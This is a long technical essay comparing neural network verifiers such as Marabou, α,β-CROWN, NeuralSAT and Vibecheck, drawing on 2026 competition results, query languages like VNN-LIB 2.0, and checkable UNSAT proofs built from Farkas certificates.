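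PyRAT's move to a GPU machine in 2026 gives a rough measure of what a GPU adds. Sixteen of that year's 24 benchmarks appear to be the previous year's regular track, some of them in new versions. PyRAT's total on those sixteen rose from 1,228 points to about 1,427. NeuralSAT serves as a control, because the reports list the same GPU machine and source code version for it in both years. Without its 2026 penalties, it would have scored about 1,440 on the sixteen, close to its 1,430 in 2025. PyRAT's gain of about 200 points therefore probably reflects changes to PyRAT itself. The GPU is the most obvious change, but PyRAT's developers also changed the software, so 200 points is closer to an upper limit on the GPU's effect.

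The contest also favours GPUs by having each tool work on one query at a time. König points out that a CPU verifier can run a separate query on each core, which may be more efficient than spreading one query over all of them. Someone with thousands of queries, none of them urgent, could therefore get more from the 64 threads than the contest shows. The organisers list a batch-processing mode as an idea for future editions.

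### NeuralSAT: an SMT search with a different engine

NeuralSAT, by Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, is the best available test of whether SMT-style search is a handicap. It uses DPLL(T), the standard architecture of SMT solvers, which pairs a search over true-or-false choices with a separate theory solver. Marabou's theory solver relies on the simplex method, while NeuralSAT's relies on abstraction, which uses a GPU to compute bounds on the values the network could produce under the chosen phases.

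In outline, a search of this kind repeats these steps:

1. The solver represents each undecided ReLU by a variable that is true if the ReLU is active and false if it is inactive. It picks one and sets it.
2. It applies every rule it has learned so far, which may force the phases of other ReLUs.
3. The theory solver bounds the output under these phases. If a violation is still possible, the solver returns to the first step.
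4. If the bound rules out a violation, the solver works out which phases were responsible and records a rule, or clause, that forbids this combination. It then undoes some of its choices and continues.
5. If it reaches a contradiction that depends on no choices at all, the answer is UNSAT.

The two-ReLU network from the start shows what the learned clauses add. Suppose the solver first sets h2 to active, which is a poor choice. With the original triangle for h1, the bound on y stays at 0.75, so the solver then sets h1 to active. The bound falls to 0.5, below the 0.6 required for a violation. This bound does not depend on the phase of h2, so a careful analysis yields the clause "h1 is inactive", which applies throughout the search. Under that clause y is −2·h2, which is at most 0, so the solver reaches a contradiction without any choices and answers UNSAT. A plain branch-and-bound search that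 started with h2 and did not recompute its ranges would have examined both phases of h1 twice, once for each phase of h2.

NeuralSAT came second in 2025, when it solved 95% as many queries as α,β-CROWN and proved 93% as many properties. In 2026 both figures fell to 83%, and it placed fourth. It would have placed third without penalties, and the rest of the decline probably comes from the eight benchmarks added to the regular track. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT scored 425 of the 800 points available on those benchmarks, while α,β-CROWN scored 761.5. NeuralSAT has no results on lsnc or the traffic-sign benchmark.

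An SMT search can therefore perform close to the top. NeuralSAT is also closer to a textbook SMT solver than the Marabou entries were, since it already had full clause learning, which Marabou gained only later. If SMT-style search were a serious disadvantage, it should have hurt NeuralSAT's results more than Marabou's.

The comparison between NeuralSAT and Marabou is limited because NeuralSAT still uses some linear programs, and the two tools differ in programming language, supported layers and hardware. NeuralSAT's results also do not show how much its learned clauses contribute.

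The contest may understate the benefit of clause learning because its queries are independent. Programs that explain a network's output run many similar queries on the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, by Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, proposes reusing learned conflicts across such queries. Existing verifiers typically discard these conflicts after each query and then search the same infeasible branches again.

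### Linear programs or bound propagation

The β-CROWN experiment described earlier is the most direct evidence about the engine. Bound propagation was about ten times as fast as solving linear programs with the same splitting rule, and also about ten times as fast on one CPU core with a better rule. The slower verifier was not Marabou, so applying the result to Marabou is an inference.

A comparison from the 2026 contest suggests the same thing. nnenum tracks the values a network can reach as star sets, which are regions described by linear constraints, and solves linear programs with the open-source solver GLPK. SuperSimple ran on the same machine and uses only bound propagation. The table shows how many properties each proved.

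| Benchmark | Parameters per network | nnenum | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 262 | 161 | 418 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 79 | 120 | 121 |

On the two benchmarks with small networks, nnenum proved far more properties than SuperSimple, which cannot split queries. On the malware classifiers, bound propagation without splitting proved 41 more properties than nnenum and nearly matched α,β-CROWN. nnenum and SuperSimple differ in other ways, and nnenum also uses faster approximations before its linear programs. Still, nnenum's results resemble those of Marabou, which is competitive when each linear program is small and falls further behind as the networks grow.

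Marabou's own bound propagation should settle many easy queries before they reach the simplex engine. But its slopes are fixed, so it leaves more work for the linear solver than a method that tunes them.

Some of the simplex engine's running time comes from Marabou's implementation rather than the simplex method. Besides the faster case splits described earlier, Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made one of Marabou's preprocessing passes about 60 times faster. Their runtime evaluation compares Marabou only with an early version of itself, so it doesn't measure the gap between Marabou and α,β-CROWN.

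### One branching idea in two verifiers

A search can also be slow because it splits on the wrong ReLUs. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* tested lookahead as a remedy in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Most splitting rules estimate a split's value from information already available, whereas lookahead tries several splits, checks what follows from each, undoes them and then commits to the best.

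In Marabou, the method first picks the ten ReLUs whose phase seems most undecided. For each one it simulates the active and inactive cases, then a further split inside each case, and counts how many other ReLUs become fixed. If one case fixes a ReLUs and the other fixes b, the score is

a·b / (a + b + 1)

This favours balanced splits. A split that fixes five ReLUs on each side scores about 2.3, while one that fixes nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8. Simulation takes time, so Marabou uses lookahead only for the top five levels of the search tree, where a bad choice wastes the most work. Below that, it uses an ordinary rule.

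Each query ran on four CPU cores with a 30-minute limit. The experiments combined lookahead with two ordinary rules: BaBSR, which estimates how much a split would improve the bounds, and pseudo-impact, the DeepSoI-based rule that Marabou already used. The table shows the number of queries solved. NAP is a set of queries whose input regions come from patterns of active and inactive units.

| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
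|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| nn4sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Digits, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

Across all three benchmarks, lookahead raised the number of solved queries by only 2% to 3%, although the paper's headline figure is a 57% gain on NAP. The NAP gain was also sensitive to the settings. Other combinations of depth and number of candidates solved between 36 and 47 queries, with no clear pattern. Solving times for individual queries could change a great deal, falling from 538 seconds to 66 for one nn4sys query and rising from 0.2 seconds to 2.5 for an easy NAP query.

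α,β-CROWN already used a rule that simulates one split ahead. Extending this to two for the first five rounds solved 619 of 1,072 queries instead of 617. Among the proofs that needed branching, the average speedup on each network was between 15% and 24%. These runs used an A100 GPU, 96 CPU cores and time limits of 200 to 450 seconds, so nobody can compare their totals with Marabou's. They also scored splits by the improvement in bounds instead of the number of fixed ReLUs. Each half of the study compares versions of one tool.

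Marabou lacked a kind of lookahead that α,β-CROWN already had. Adding it brought a gain of a few per cent, which is small compared with the gap in 2023, when Marabou proved about half as many properties as α,β-CROWN. A different search, such as one that also learns clauses, might gain more, but branching at the top of the tree does not seem to be the main problem.

### Eight verifiers with default settings

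König's study compares the tools directly, without help from their developers. It uses classifiers from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 images, and checks the robustness of each on 100 images. Every tool ran with its default settings and a one-hour limit per query. CPU tools had one core and 3 gigabytes of memory, and GPU tools had a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer card from 2017. The experiments used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

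The table gives the number of queries solved on networks that use only ReLUs, for a pixel change of up to 0.012. There were 2,500 queries for each kind of image.

| Verifier | Hardware | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | one CPU core | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | one CPU core | 1,754 | 76 |
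| Marabou | one CPU core | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | one CPU core | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | one CPU core | 358 | 307 |

On the same hardware, VeriNet solved 80% more digit queries than Marabou and more than twice as many CIFAR-10 queries. VeriNet, like Neurify, uses symbolic intervals, a form of bound propagation, so this result again suggests that the engine affects how many queries a verifier solves, even without a GPU.

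Errors and memory limits, rather than slow solving, caused a large part of Marabou's shortfall. On CIFAR-10, 1,400 of its 2,100 failures were errors, mostly because the software could not process the network. The other CPU tools had at least as many errors. König ran all five tools through a common interface, and they might have had fewer errors if run through their own programs. On the digits, 593 of Marabou's 1,499 failures came from running out of memory, which would be much less likely on the competition's 256-gigabyte machine.

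To compare the two groups at equal cost, König cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds per query, a factor of 46.9, which is the ratio between two Amazon rental prices. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the digit queries, two fewer than with the full hour. König presents this calculation as illustrative because the rented machines differ from the ones in the study.

The study also measured what each verifier adds to the others. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of queries that only it can solve. This measure can undervalue good tools. If A and B solve the same three queries and C solves only one other query, A and B each have a marginal contribution of zero and C has one. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging the number of newly solved queries each tool adds over every possible order of combining the tools. In the example, A and B each get 1.5 and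 C gets 1.

Across nine sizes of pixel change, Marabou had the largest marginal contribution of all eight tools on the digit networks. It accounted for 44% of the queries that only one tool solved, compared with 3% for α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10, Marabou's share was zero. Among the CPU tools alone, Marabou's Shapley value on the digits was 19% of the total, behind VeriNet with 32% and nnenum with 30%. (The values for all eight tools together do not fit the study's own definition. nnenum solved 15,144 of 22,500 queries, which guarantees it at least 8% of the total, but the table lists 3%.)

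The 44% is less impressive than it sounds. Marabou was the only CPU tool to solve 784 of the digit queries, which is at most 3.5% of the total, and including the GPU tools can only reduce that number. Answers that no other tool can reproduce are also hard to check. Almost all of Marabou's answers on the digit queries were UNSAT, and König treated an instance as UNSAT when a verifier returned no counterexample. Marabou has given enough wrong or unsupported answers in competitions to make this a concern.

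König found a similar pattern in the 2022 competition, where the teams had tuned their tools and the machines cost about the same. On convolutional and residual networks, α,β-CROWN solved 312 queries and Marabou 122, but Marabou was the only tool to solve 36 queries, and α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve 15. On fully connected networks, α,β-CROWN solved 448 queries and Marabou 404, and every query Marabou solved was also solved by at least one other tool.

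Running several verifiers side by side can therefore be worthwhile. On the CIFAR-10 networks, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 queries with half an hour each, while Neurify alone solved 915 in an hour. The study supports keeping Marabou available for hard queries on networks the size of digit classifiers, but not trying it first.

### Tuning and the choice of benchmarks

Tuning affects rankings, but it cannot explain the whole gap. α,β-CROWN beat every other GPU tool in the 2022 competition with settings its developers had chosen. In König's study, it ran with default settings and solved about 500 fewer CIFAR-10 queries than BaDNB. König attributes the different result mainly to the study's larger and more varied set of networks. NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, still came second in 2025.

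The choice of benchmark queries also affects the measured gap. For a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provably robust, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds, then chose 60 based on its running times. α,β-CROWN had solved 42 of these and timed out on the other 18. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. A selection based on Marabou's running times might have produced smaller differences.

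### Vibecheck and the cost of engineering

α,β-CROWN builds on years of work by a large group, so one could suspect that its lead reflects effort more than method. Vibecheck makes this explanation less convincing, because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak needed only two months, with Claude Code running mostly on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, to build a tool that came second. It entered every benchmark, which nnenum, a much older tool from the same laboratory, did not.

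Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum's 2026 entry, so it is an unusually close comparison for Vibecheck. The CPU verifier nnenum, which relies on linear programs, solved 1,378 queries, while Vibecheck solved 3,108. The comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the GPU and how much from the engine, because Vibecheck changed both.

Two months was enough to build Vibecheck partly because the α,β-CROWN team had published its methods and code, the competition supplied thousands of test queries, and Bak had been building verifiers for years. A coding agent also does a great deal of engineering in two months, so Vibecheck shows that engineering has become quick where the method is public, not that it is unimportant.

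Missing layer types, memory problems and faulty output files probably account for some of Marabou's lost points, and they should now take little work to fix as well. A similar effort should close most of the gap if such problems caused most of the shortfall, but it would help much less if the main cause was solving linear programs, unless the developers also replaced the engine. Nobody has yet published a simplex-based solver rebuilt in this way, though that experiment would best separate the two explanations.

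## Which queries each kind of verifier can answer

Marabou's developers cite the range of queries it accepts as one of its advantages. Bound-propagation tools can also handle any Boolean combination of linear constraints on a ReLU network, because a few extra layers can compute the combination. Users who need more than robustness queries can therefore still use GPU tools, but they have to re-encode the query and sometimes get looser bounds.

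### The forms a query can take

Cordeiro and colleagues group properties by meaning. Local robustness is a geometric property, the ACAS Xu rules are domain-specific, and hyper-properties, such as global robustness, must hold for any input, not only those near the training data. For a verifier, the logical form matters more. Local robustness and an ACAS Xu rule have much the same form, since each consists of a box of inputs and a few inequalities on the outputs.

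The table sorts queries by the form of the violation, with examples from the 2026 competition.

| Form of the violation | Example |
|---|---|
| One box of inputs, one output inequality | tllverifybench: the output is above (or below) a given number |
| One box, any of several output inequalities | 100-class image classifiers: one of 99 wrong classes scores higher |
| One box, several output inequalities at once | yolo: no predicted bounding box finds the object |
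| Any of several input regions, each with its own output condition | nn4sys: a prediction leaves the interval allowed for its input range |
| An inequality containing both inputs and outputs | LinearizeNN: the output strays too far from a linear function of the input |
| Several evaluations of one network or of different networks | Monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu |

### Alternatives as cases or as bounds

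An SMT solver can handle "or" the same way it handles a ReLU, which is already a choice between two sets of linear constraints. Marabou has a built-in constraint type for disjunctions, alongside those for ReLU and maximum. Suppose the two-ReLU network introduced earlier must keep y strictly between −0.6 and 0.6. The violation is then "y ≥ 0.6 or y ≤ −0.6". If the linear solver proposes a point with y = 0.2, which does not satisfy the disjunction, Marabou can split on the disjunction as it would on a ReLU. One branch raises the lower bound of y to 0.6, and the other lowers its upper bound to −0.6.

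For a longer expression, Marabou adds variables, as it does for ReLUs. Wu and colleagues give the example y = max(x1, x2), where the added variables are a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2, and the two cases are a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≤ 0. The solver can also postpone the disjunction and split on ReLUs first, so that the alternatives share the work done higher in the search tree.

A bound-propagation tool can compute one bound per alternative. On the two-ReLU network, the upper bound on y is 0.75 before any split. The lower bound is −0.5, because h1 ≥ x + 0.5 and h2 ≤ 0.5(x + 1). The second alternative, y ≤ −0.6, is therefore impossible, and the search continues with only the first. A classifier with 100 classes needs 99 such bounds, so the backward pass starts with 99 rows of coefficients instead of one, which GPUs handle well.

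Alternatives over the inputs are even easier to handle, because branch-and-bound already keeps a list of subproblems and the tool can put every input region on it at the start. The tool can also run each alternative as a separate query, as PICID does, but this repeats some work.

Conjunctions need more care because a violation must satisfy all the inequalities at once. A tool can discard a subproblem if its bounds rule out any one of them. But even after the search has fixed every ReLU, the bounds may not rule out any single inequality, since one might fail only in the left half of the remaining region and another only in the right half. Some weighted sum of the constraints then always gives a contradiction, and a tool can search for the weights using gradients, much as β-CROWN tunes its multipliers for split conditions.

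The yolo benchmark has this form. The property holds if at least one bounding box still finds the object, so a violation requires every box to fail. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, and that Vibecheck and NeuralSAT proved 64 each.

### Compiling logic into layers

The most general method turns the whole condition into part of the network. Write each inequality of the violation as g ≥ 0, where g is a linear expression. Then "g1 ≥ 0 or g2 ≥ 0" holds exactly when the larger of the two is at least 0, and "g1 ≥ 0 and g2 ≥ 0" holds exactly when the smaller is. Both functions need only one ReLU:

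max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

By nesting these, one can reduce any combination of "and" and "or" to a single output v and the query v ≥ 0. That is the simplest form in the table, which every verifier accepts. (Negation is not a problem, because the negation of a linear inequality is another linear inequality, apart from whether it includes the boundary.)

The new ReLUs need relaxing like any others, and this can weaken the bound. Suppose the tool knows that g1 and g2 both lie between −1 and −0.1, but nothing about how they are related. Separate bounds prove at once that neither alternative can reach 0. In the compiled version, g2 − g1 lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the triangle relaxation gives

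max(g1, g2) ≤ 0.5·g1 + 0.5·g2 + 0.45 ≤ 0.35

This is above 0, so the tool has to split on the new ReLU. The maximum equals g2 in one half and g1 in the other, and both are at most −0.1. The SMT solver makes the same case split on the disjunction. Bounding g1 and g2 separately avoids the split in this example.

Benchmark authors had been building parts of the query into the network by hand for years. The ml4acopf networks predict settings for a power grid. Their authors added a second part that computes how far each prediction violates the physical constraints, because those constraints contain sines and cosines, which the query language does not support. In the cersyve benchmark, each network file contains a controller, the dynamics of the system it controls and the safety constraints. For dist-shift, Marabou's developers joined an image generator to a digit classifier.

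Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, automates the step. It takes a network and a query and produces one model that expresses whether the query is satisfiable. Agate finished last in 2026, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, so its score is weak evidence about the idea. It still proved 254 properties, including 85 on ACAS Xu.

### Boolean formulas as networks

Compilation also addresses the concern that rewriting a query as a list of alternatives can make the list grow exponentially. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark is a severe test of this. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random 3-SAT formula, a conjunction of clauses such as "p or not q or r". The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables and up to five times as many clauses. Half are satisfiable and half are not, and Manino knew which in advance.

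Each network has one hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable. An encoding of this size can work as follows. The input for each variable ranges from 0 to 1. For the clause above, the unit computes

ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r)

With inputs of 0 or 1, each clause's unit is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The second output sums ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over the variables. Each term is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between, so the query rules out fractional inputs by requiring this output to be at most 0.

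The network needs 100 units to represent 100 three-literal clauses, while writing the same formula out as a list of alternatives could take 3¹⁰⁰ entries, one for each way of choosing a literal from every clause.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 queries, with about 100 seconds for each query. All four ran on a GPU machine. PyRAT solved 89, while nnenum, which relies on linear programs, proved only 3 of the 50 unsatisfiable cases.

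GPU verifiers can therefore handle queries that consist almost entirely of logic, though the results don't show how much bound propagation contributed. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright can all use a MILP solver as well, and MILP solvers are well suited to small problems whose inputs must be 0 or 1. The formulas are also small by the standards of SAT solvers, which usually solve random 3-SAT problems with 100 variables almost instantly.

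### Inputs and outputs in one inequality

The LinearizeNN benchmark, by Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, concerns a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its authors had approximated the controller by a set of linear models, each valid in its own region, and wanted to prove that the approximation error stays within limits. For every input x in a region, the output Y should satisfy

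A·x + b + lower margin ≤ Y ≤ A·x + b + upper margin

The bounds on Y depend on x, and the paper treats this as beyond what VNN-LIB allowed. Its workaround adds a skip connection that carries the inputs to the outputs, followed by a linear layer that computes the required expression. The query then constrains only outputs.

Neither addition contains a ReLU, so this re-encoding adds no relaxation error. Bound propagation can even do without it. The backward pass ends with a linear function of the input, and the tool can add the extra input terms to that function before taking its maximum. On the two-ReLU network, consider the largest value of y + x. The separate maxima are 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5. Bound propagation keeps the two together:

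y + x ≤ 0.75 + (0.75 − 2a)x + x = 0.75 + (1.75 − 2a)x

With the slope a at 0.875, the x term vanishes and the bound is 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5.

Nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and the CPU tool nnenum, solved all 60 LinearizeNN queries in 2026. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved only 14 of the 59 true properties. Most of these queries therefore needed more than a single pass of bound computation, but the form of the constraint did not prevent the nine tools from solving them.

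A similar constraint appears in work with Marabou. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, describes a car that must stay on the road in an unpredictable crosswind. A neural network takes the current and previous sensor readings, x and y, and returns a change in velocity. The car never leaves the road, however long it drives, if

|controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

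for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25. Vehicle, the specification language introduced earlier, turns the negation into two Marabou queries, one for each way of breaking the limit. After it rescales the inputs, the first query contains the inequality 16·x0 − 8·x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75. Here the "or" never reaches Marabou, and each query has the same form as one half of a LinearizeNN property.

### Two copies of one network

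Some properties, such as monotonicity and equivalence, compare two evaluations. A network is monotonic if a larger input never gives a smaller output. Two networks are equivalent if they give the same or nearly the same output on every input. A violation of either property involves two sets of hidden units, and the verifier must keep track of how they are related, which is difficult.

If two copies of the two-ReLU network, y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x), receive the same x between −1 and 1, the difference between their outputs is always 0. Each output ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so a tool that bounds the copies separately has to allow for one being 0.5 while the other is −0.5, which gives a bound of 1 on the difference.

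Sharing the variable x does not help if the tool still relaxes each ReLU in each copy separately. At x = 0, the first output can then be as high as 0.75 and the second as low as −0.5, so the bound on the difference is 1.25. This is worse than 1 because the relaxed ranges are wider than the exact ones.

The shared input becomes useful once the search splits into cases. For x between 0 and 1, both copies compute 0.5 − x, so their difference is exactly 0. The same happens in the other two linear pieces, so three cases complete the proof. If the tool instead bounds each copy's output separately, the piece from 0 to 1 still allows a difference of 1. To bring the bound below 0.01, the tool would have to cut the sloping parts of the graph into slices narrower than 0.01, about 150 in all. The number of slices grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

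Sharing the hidden units works even better. Corresponding ReLUs then have equal inputs and so equal outputs, which lets the verifier prove that the difference is 0 without any split.

This shortcut doesn't work when the inputs differ, but some of the benefit remains. Suppose the second copy receives x + d, with d between 0 and 0.1. Raising a ReLU's input by d raises its output by between 0 and d. Each hidden unit therefore grows by at most 0.1, and the second output minus the first lies between −0.2 and 0.1. The true range is −0.1 to 0.1, while bounding the two copies separately would again give −1 to 1. These relations between pairs of ReLUs are linear inequalities, so a simplex solver can add them to its constraints, and a bound-propagation tool can give them multipliers, as GCP-CROWN does for cutting planes.

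A verifier can use such inequalities only if it can match the corresponding units in the two copies of the network. The earlier query language required users to merge both copies into one network file, which does not explicitly record which units correspond. For example, users had to do this for the nn4sys benchmark, which checks that some networks give a larger output for the larger of two inputs.

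### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query was limited to a single network, which was assumed to have only one input and one output. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to merging models as a workaround because solvers cannot share bounds between copies of the same network and the merged file is not the one the user will deploy.

Sources disagree about whether version 1.0 allowed linear expressions such as those in LinearizeNN. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor. Both are probably partly right. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, every team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted different variants. A benchmark author could not assume that every tool would read an inequality that mixed inputs and outputs.

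A version 2.0 query begins by declaring its networks, with the names, types and dimensions of their inputs and outputs. It can also declare hidden values for use in the constraints. The constraints combine comparisons using "and" and "or". These comparisons may contain sums and products of any declared values, so constraints can be non-linear.

A query can optionally declare two networks "equal-to" each other, meaning they are the same model file, or "isomorphic-to" each other, meaning they have the same structure but possibly different weights, as after retraining. Solvers can then transfer bounds from one network to the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to make the solvers much more efficient.

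The language still cannot compare a 16-bit value with a 32-bit one, even though isomorphic networks may use different number formats. A user comparing a compressed network with its original therefore has to declare all the values as real numbers. Queries are also still limited to checking whether some input meets the constraints, so the language cannot express properties of the form "for every x there is a y". Vehicle's compiler also has to detect and reject such properties before it calls Marabou.

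### The first results with the new format

All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track came in both versions of the language. Four benchmarks in the extended track, with 50 queries each, came only in version 2.0. The table shows how many properties each tool proved and how many violations it found. A dash means the tool has no results.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
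| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – |
| Smart-turn multimodal | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – |

α,β-CROWN solved all 200 queries within the limit of about 100 seconds each. NNV also found all 50 violations in the monotonic set. (In the cruise-control row, α,β-CROWN's 34 proofs and the 17 violations found by others add up to 51 for 50 queries. The rules permit this, because they credit a counterexample that misses an output limit by up to 0.0001 without treating it as a refutation.)

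The isomorphic set is the most informative, since most of its queries required a proof. The report doesn't describe how the set was built, but its name and format suggest that it compares ACAS Xu networks with different weights. PyRAT proved more of these properties than Vibecheck, although Vibecheck finished well ahead of it overall. PyRAT's team credits its relational zonotopes, which represent the values in a network as linear functions of shared variables and so preserve relations between inputs and between networks. The monotonic set is much less informative because every query had a counterexample, so a tool could get full marks without being able to prove anything about two copies of a network.

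These results refute the strong form of the expressiveness argument, that GPU tools cannot answer queries about several networks. Marabou did not enter, so any estimate of its score on these queries is an inference from its features and its earlier results on single ACAS Xu networks. The networks in these queries are small, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs each if they match the original ACAS Xu networks. A query about two copies of a large image classifier would be a much harder test of bound sharing.

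NeuralSAT is missing from the table because its team entered only the regular track, so its absence is not evidence of a limitation. The cause is unclear for other missing tools, because the organisers leave out any tool that timed out on every query in a benchmark. A blank can therefore mean that the tool doesn't support the format or that its bounds were too loose.

### Queries answered only with Marabou so far

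Wu and colleagues list many applications beyond ordinary robustness whose queries Marabou accepts. The list doesn't show whether GPU tools would reject the same queries or solve them faster, which seems to depend on the application.

Some of these queries fix the phases of hidden units. Researchers have found that a network can make the same prediction whenever a certain pattern of active and inactive ReLUs occurs, and used Marabou to prove this for particular networks. In Marabou, requiring a ReLU to be active means setting the lower bound of its input to 0. β-CROWN does the same when it splits on a ReLU, so α,β-CROWN's method could start from such a pattern as if it had already made those splits. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express the query, though none of the four new benchmarks appears to use hidden units.

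A GPU tool could accept the query that searches for infinite loops in a robot's navigation, if ordinary layers can express the robot's movements. The query looks more demanding because it chains several copies of the steering network, but Marabou's own bound propagation treats the chain as one long network from the first state to the last. The loop condition then requires the output to equal the input, which is a set of linear constraints like those in LinearizeNN.

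Marabou may still have an advantage in finding the loops. A simplex solver handles an equation as one more row, whereas a gradient search has to land exactly on a point that satisfies it. This may be why gradient-based searches missed loops that Marabou found, many of them in less than a second on one core. Proving that no loop exists took longer. Five related proofs took between 6 and 14 minutes each, and an early version of Marabou finished none of them within an hour.

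Quantised networks, which use whole-number arithmetic to save memory and power, are harder to re-encode because they contain rounding steps. The output jumps at these steps, and no combination of ReLU layers can reproduce a jump exactly. Marabou has a built-in constraint for rounding, and PyRAT supports the closely related floor function, but a tool that supports such a function may still prove little about it. The traffic-sign networks in the competition contain similar jumps. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found violations for 36 of the 45 queries on these networks, and no tool proved any property. Case splits might help with such proofs, but no one has tested Marabou against the current GPU tools on these networks.

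The GPU tools accept more kinds of nonlinear functions than Marabou does. Marabou's complete search covers piecewise-linear constraints, but it has only approximate methods for products of variables. Its list of supported constraints does not include sine or cosine. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 ml4acopf queries in 2026, while Marabou solved none of the queries in the 2023 version of that benchmark.

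Convenience is still a reason to choose Marabou, because users of its Python interface don't have to wait for a tool to support a new part of the query language. This advantage is shrinking too. Daggitt shows that Vehicle can now produce VNN-LIB 2.0 queries, which other tools can also read.

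## Proofs that another program can check

A user can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer has no such simple check. Better verifiers are unlikely to change this. Verification is NP-complete, so every SAT query has short evidence. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method for producing equally short evidence for every UNSAT query would prove that NP equals coNP, which is a major open problem and may well be false. Some UNSAT proofs will therefore probably be very long.

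A long proof is still useful if a simple program can check it. Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and proving one correct is rarely feasible. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that if the verifier writes out a proof of each answer, only the proof checker has to be correct, and the checker can be much smaller.

### Farkas' lemma

Marabou's proofs use a classical theorem about linear constraints. With each equation written as "expression = 0" and each inequality as "expression ≥ 0", we can multiply each equation by any number and each inequality by any nonnegative number, then add the results. Any solution must make the total zero or more, so if all the variables cancel and leave, say, −0.1 ≥ 0, the constraints have no solution.

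Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some list of multipliers gives such a contradiction. That list is called a Farkas certificate. The checker doesn't rely on the lemma, because the contradiction proves UNSAT however the solver found the multipliers.

Marabou stores its linear constraints as equations, A·V = 0, together with a lower bound l and an upper bound u on every variable. Its certificates need only one multiplier per equation. The checker adds up the weighted equations to get a single one, c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0, and computes the largest value that the left side could have:

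(sum of cᵢ·uᵢ over positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢ·lᵢ over negative cᵢ)

If this is negative, the left side can never be 0 and the constraints contradict each other.

The simplex method produces these multipliers as a by-product. Its pivots only add multiples of equations to one another, so every row in the solver's table is a weighted sum of the original equations. When a row shows that a variable cannot reach its bound, that row's weights form the certificate.

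### A proof with two leaves

On the two-ReLU network, where y = h1 − 2·h2, h1 = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h2 = ReLU(x), a single split on h1 ruled out y ≥ 0.6. If h1 is active, y = x + 0.5 − 2·h2, and adding h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x gives 2·h2 ≥ x, so y is at most 0.5. If h1 is inactive, y is at most 0. The table gives this argument as two lists of multipliers, one for each leaf of the proof.

| Constraint | Active leaf | Inactive leaf |
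|---|---|---|
| h1 − 2·h2 − y = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 0.5 − h1 = 0 (active phase) | 1 | – |
| −h1 = 0 (inactive phase) | – | 1 |
| h2 ≥ 0 | 1 | 2 |
| h2 − x ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y − 0.6 ≥ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | −0.1 ≥ 0 | −0.6 ≥ 0 |

Neither list uses the input bounds −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, so the proof shows that the property holds for every real x, not just those in the query's range.

For a larger network, the proof is a tree with one node per split and one certificate per leaf. The checker first confirms that the constraints at the root match the query. It then goes through the tree, checking that the branches at each split are the two phases of a ReLU in the query and adding up the constraints at each leaf. It doesn't choose splits, run the simplex method or divide.

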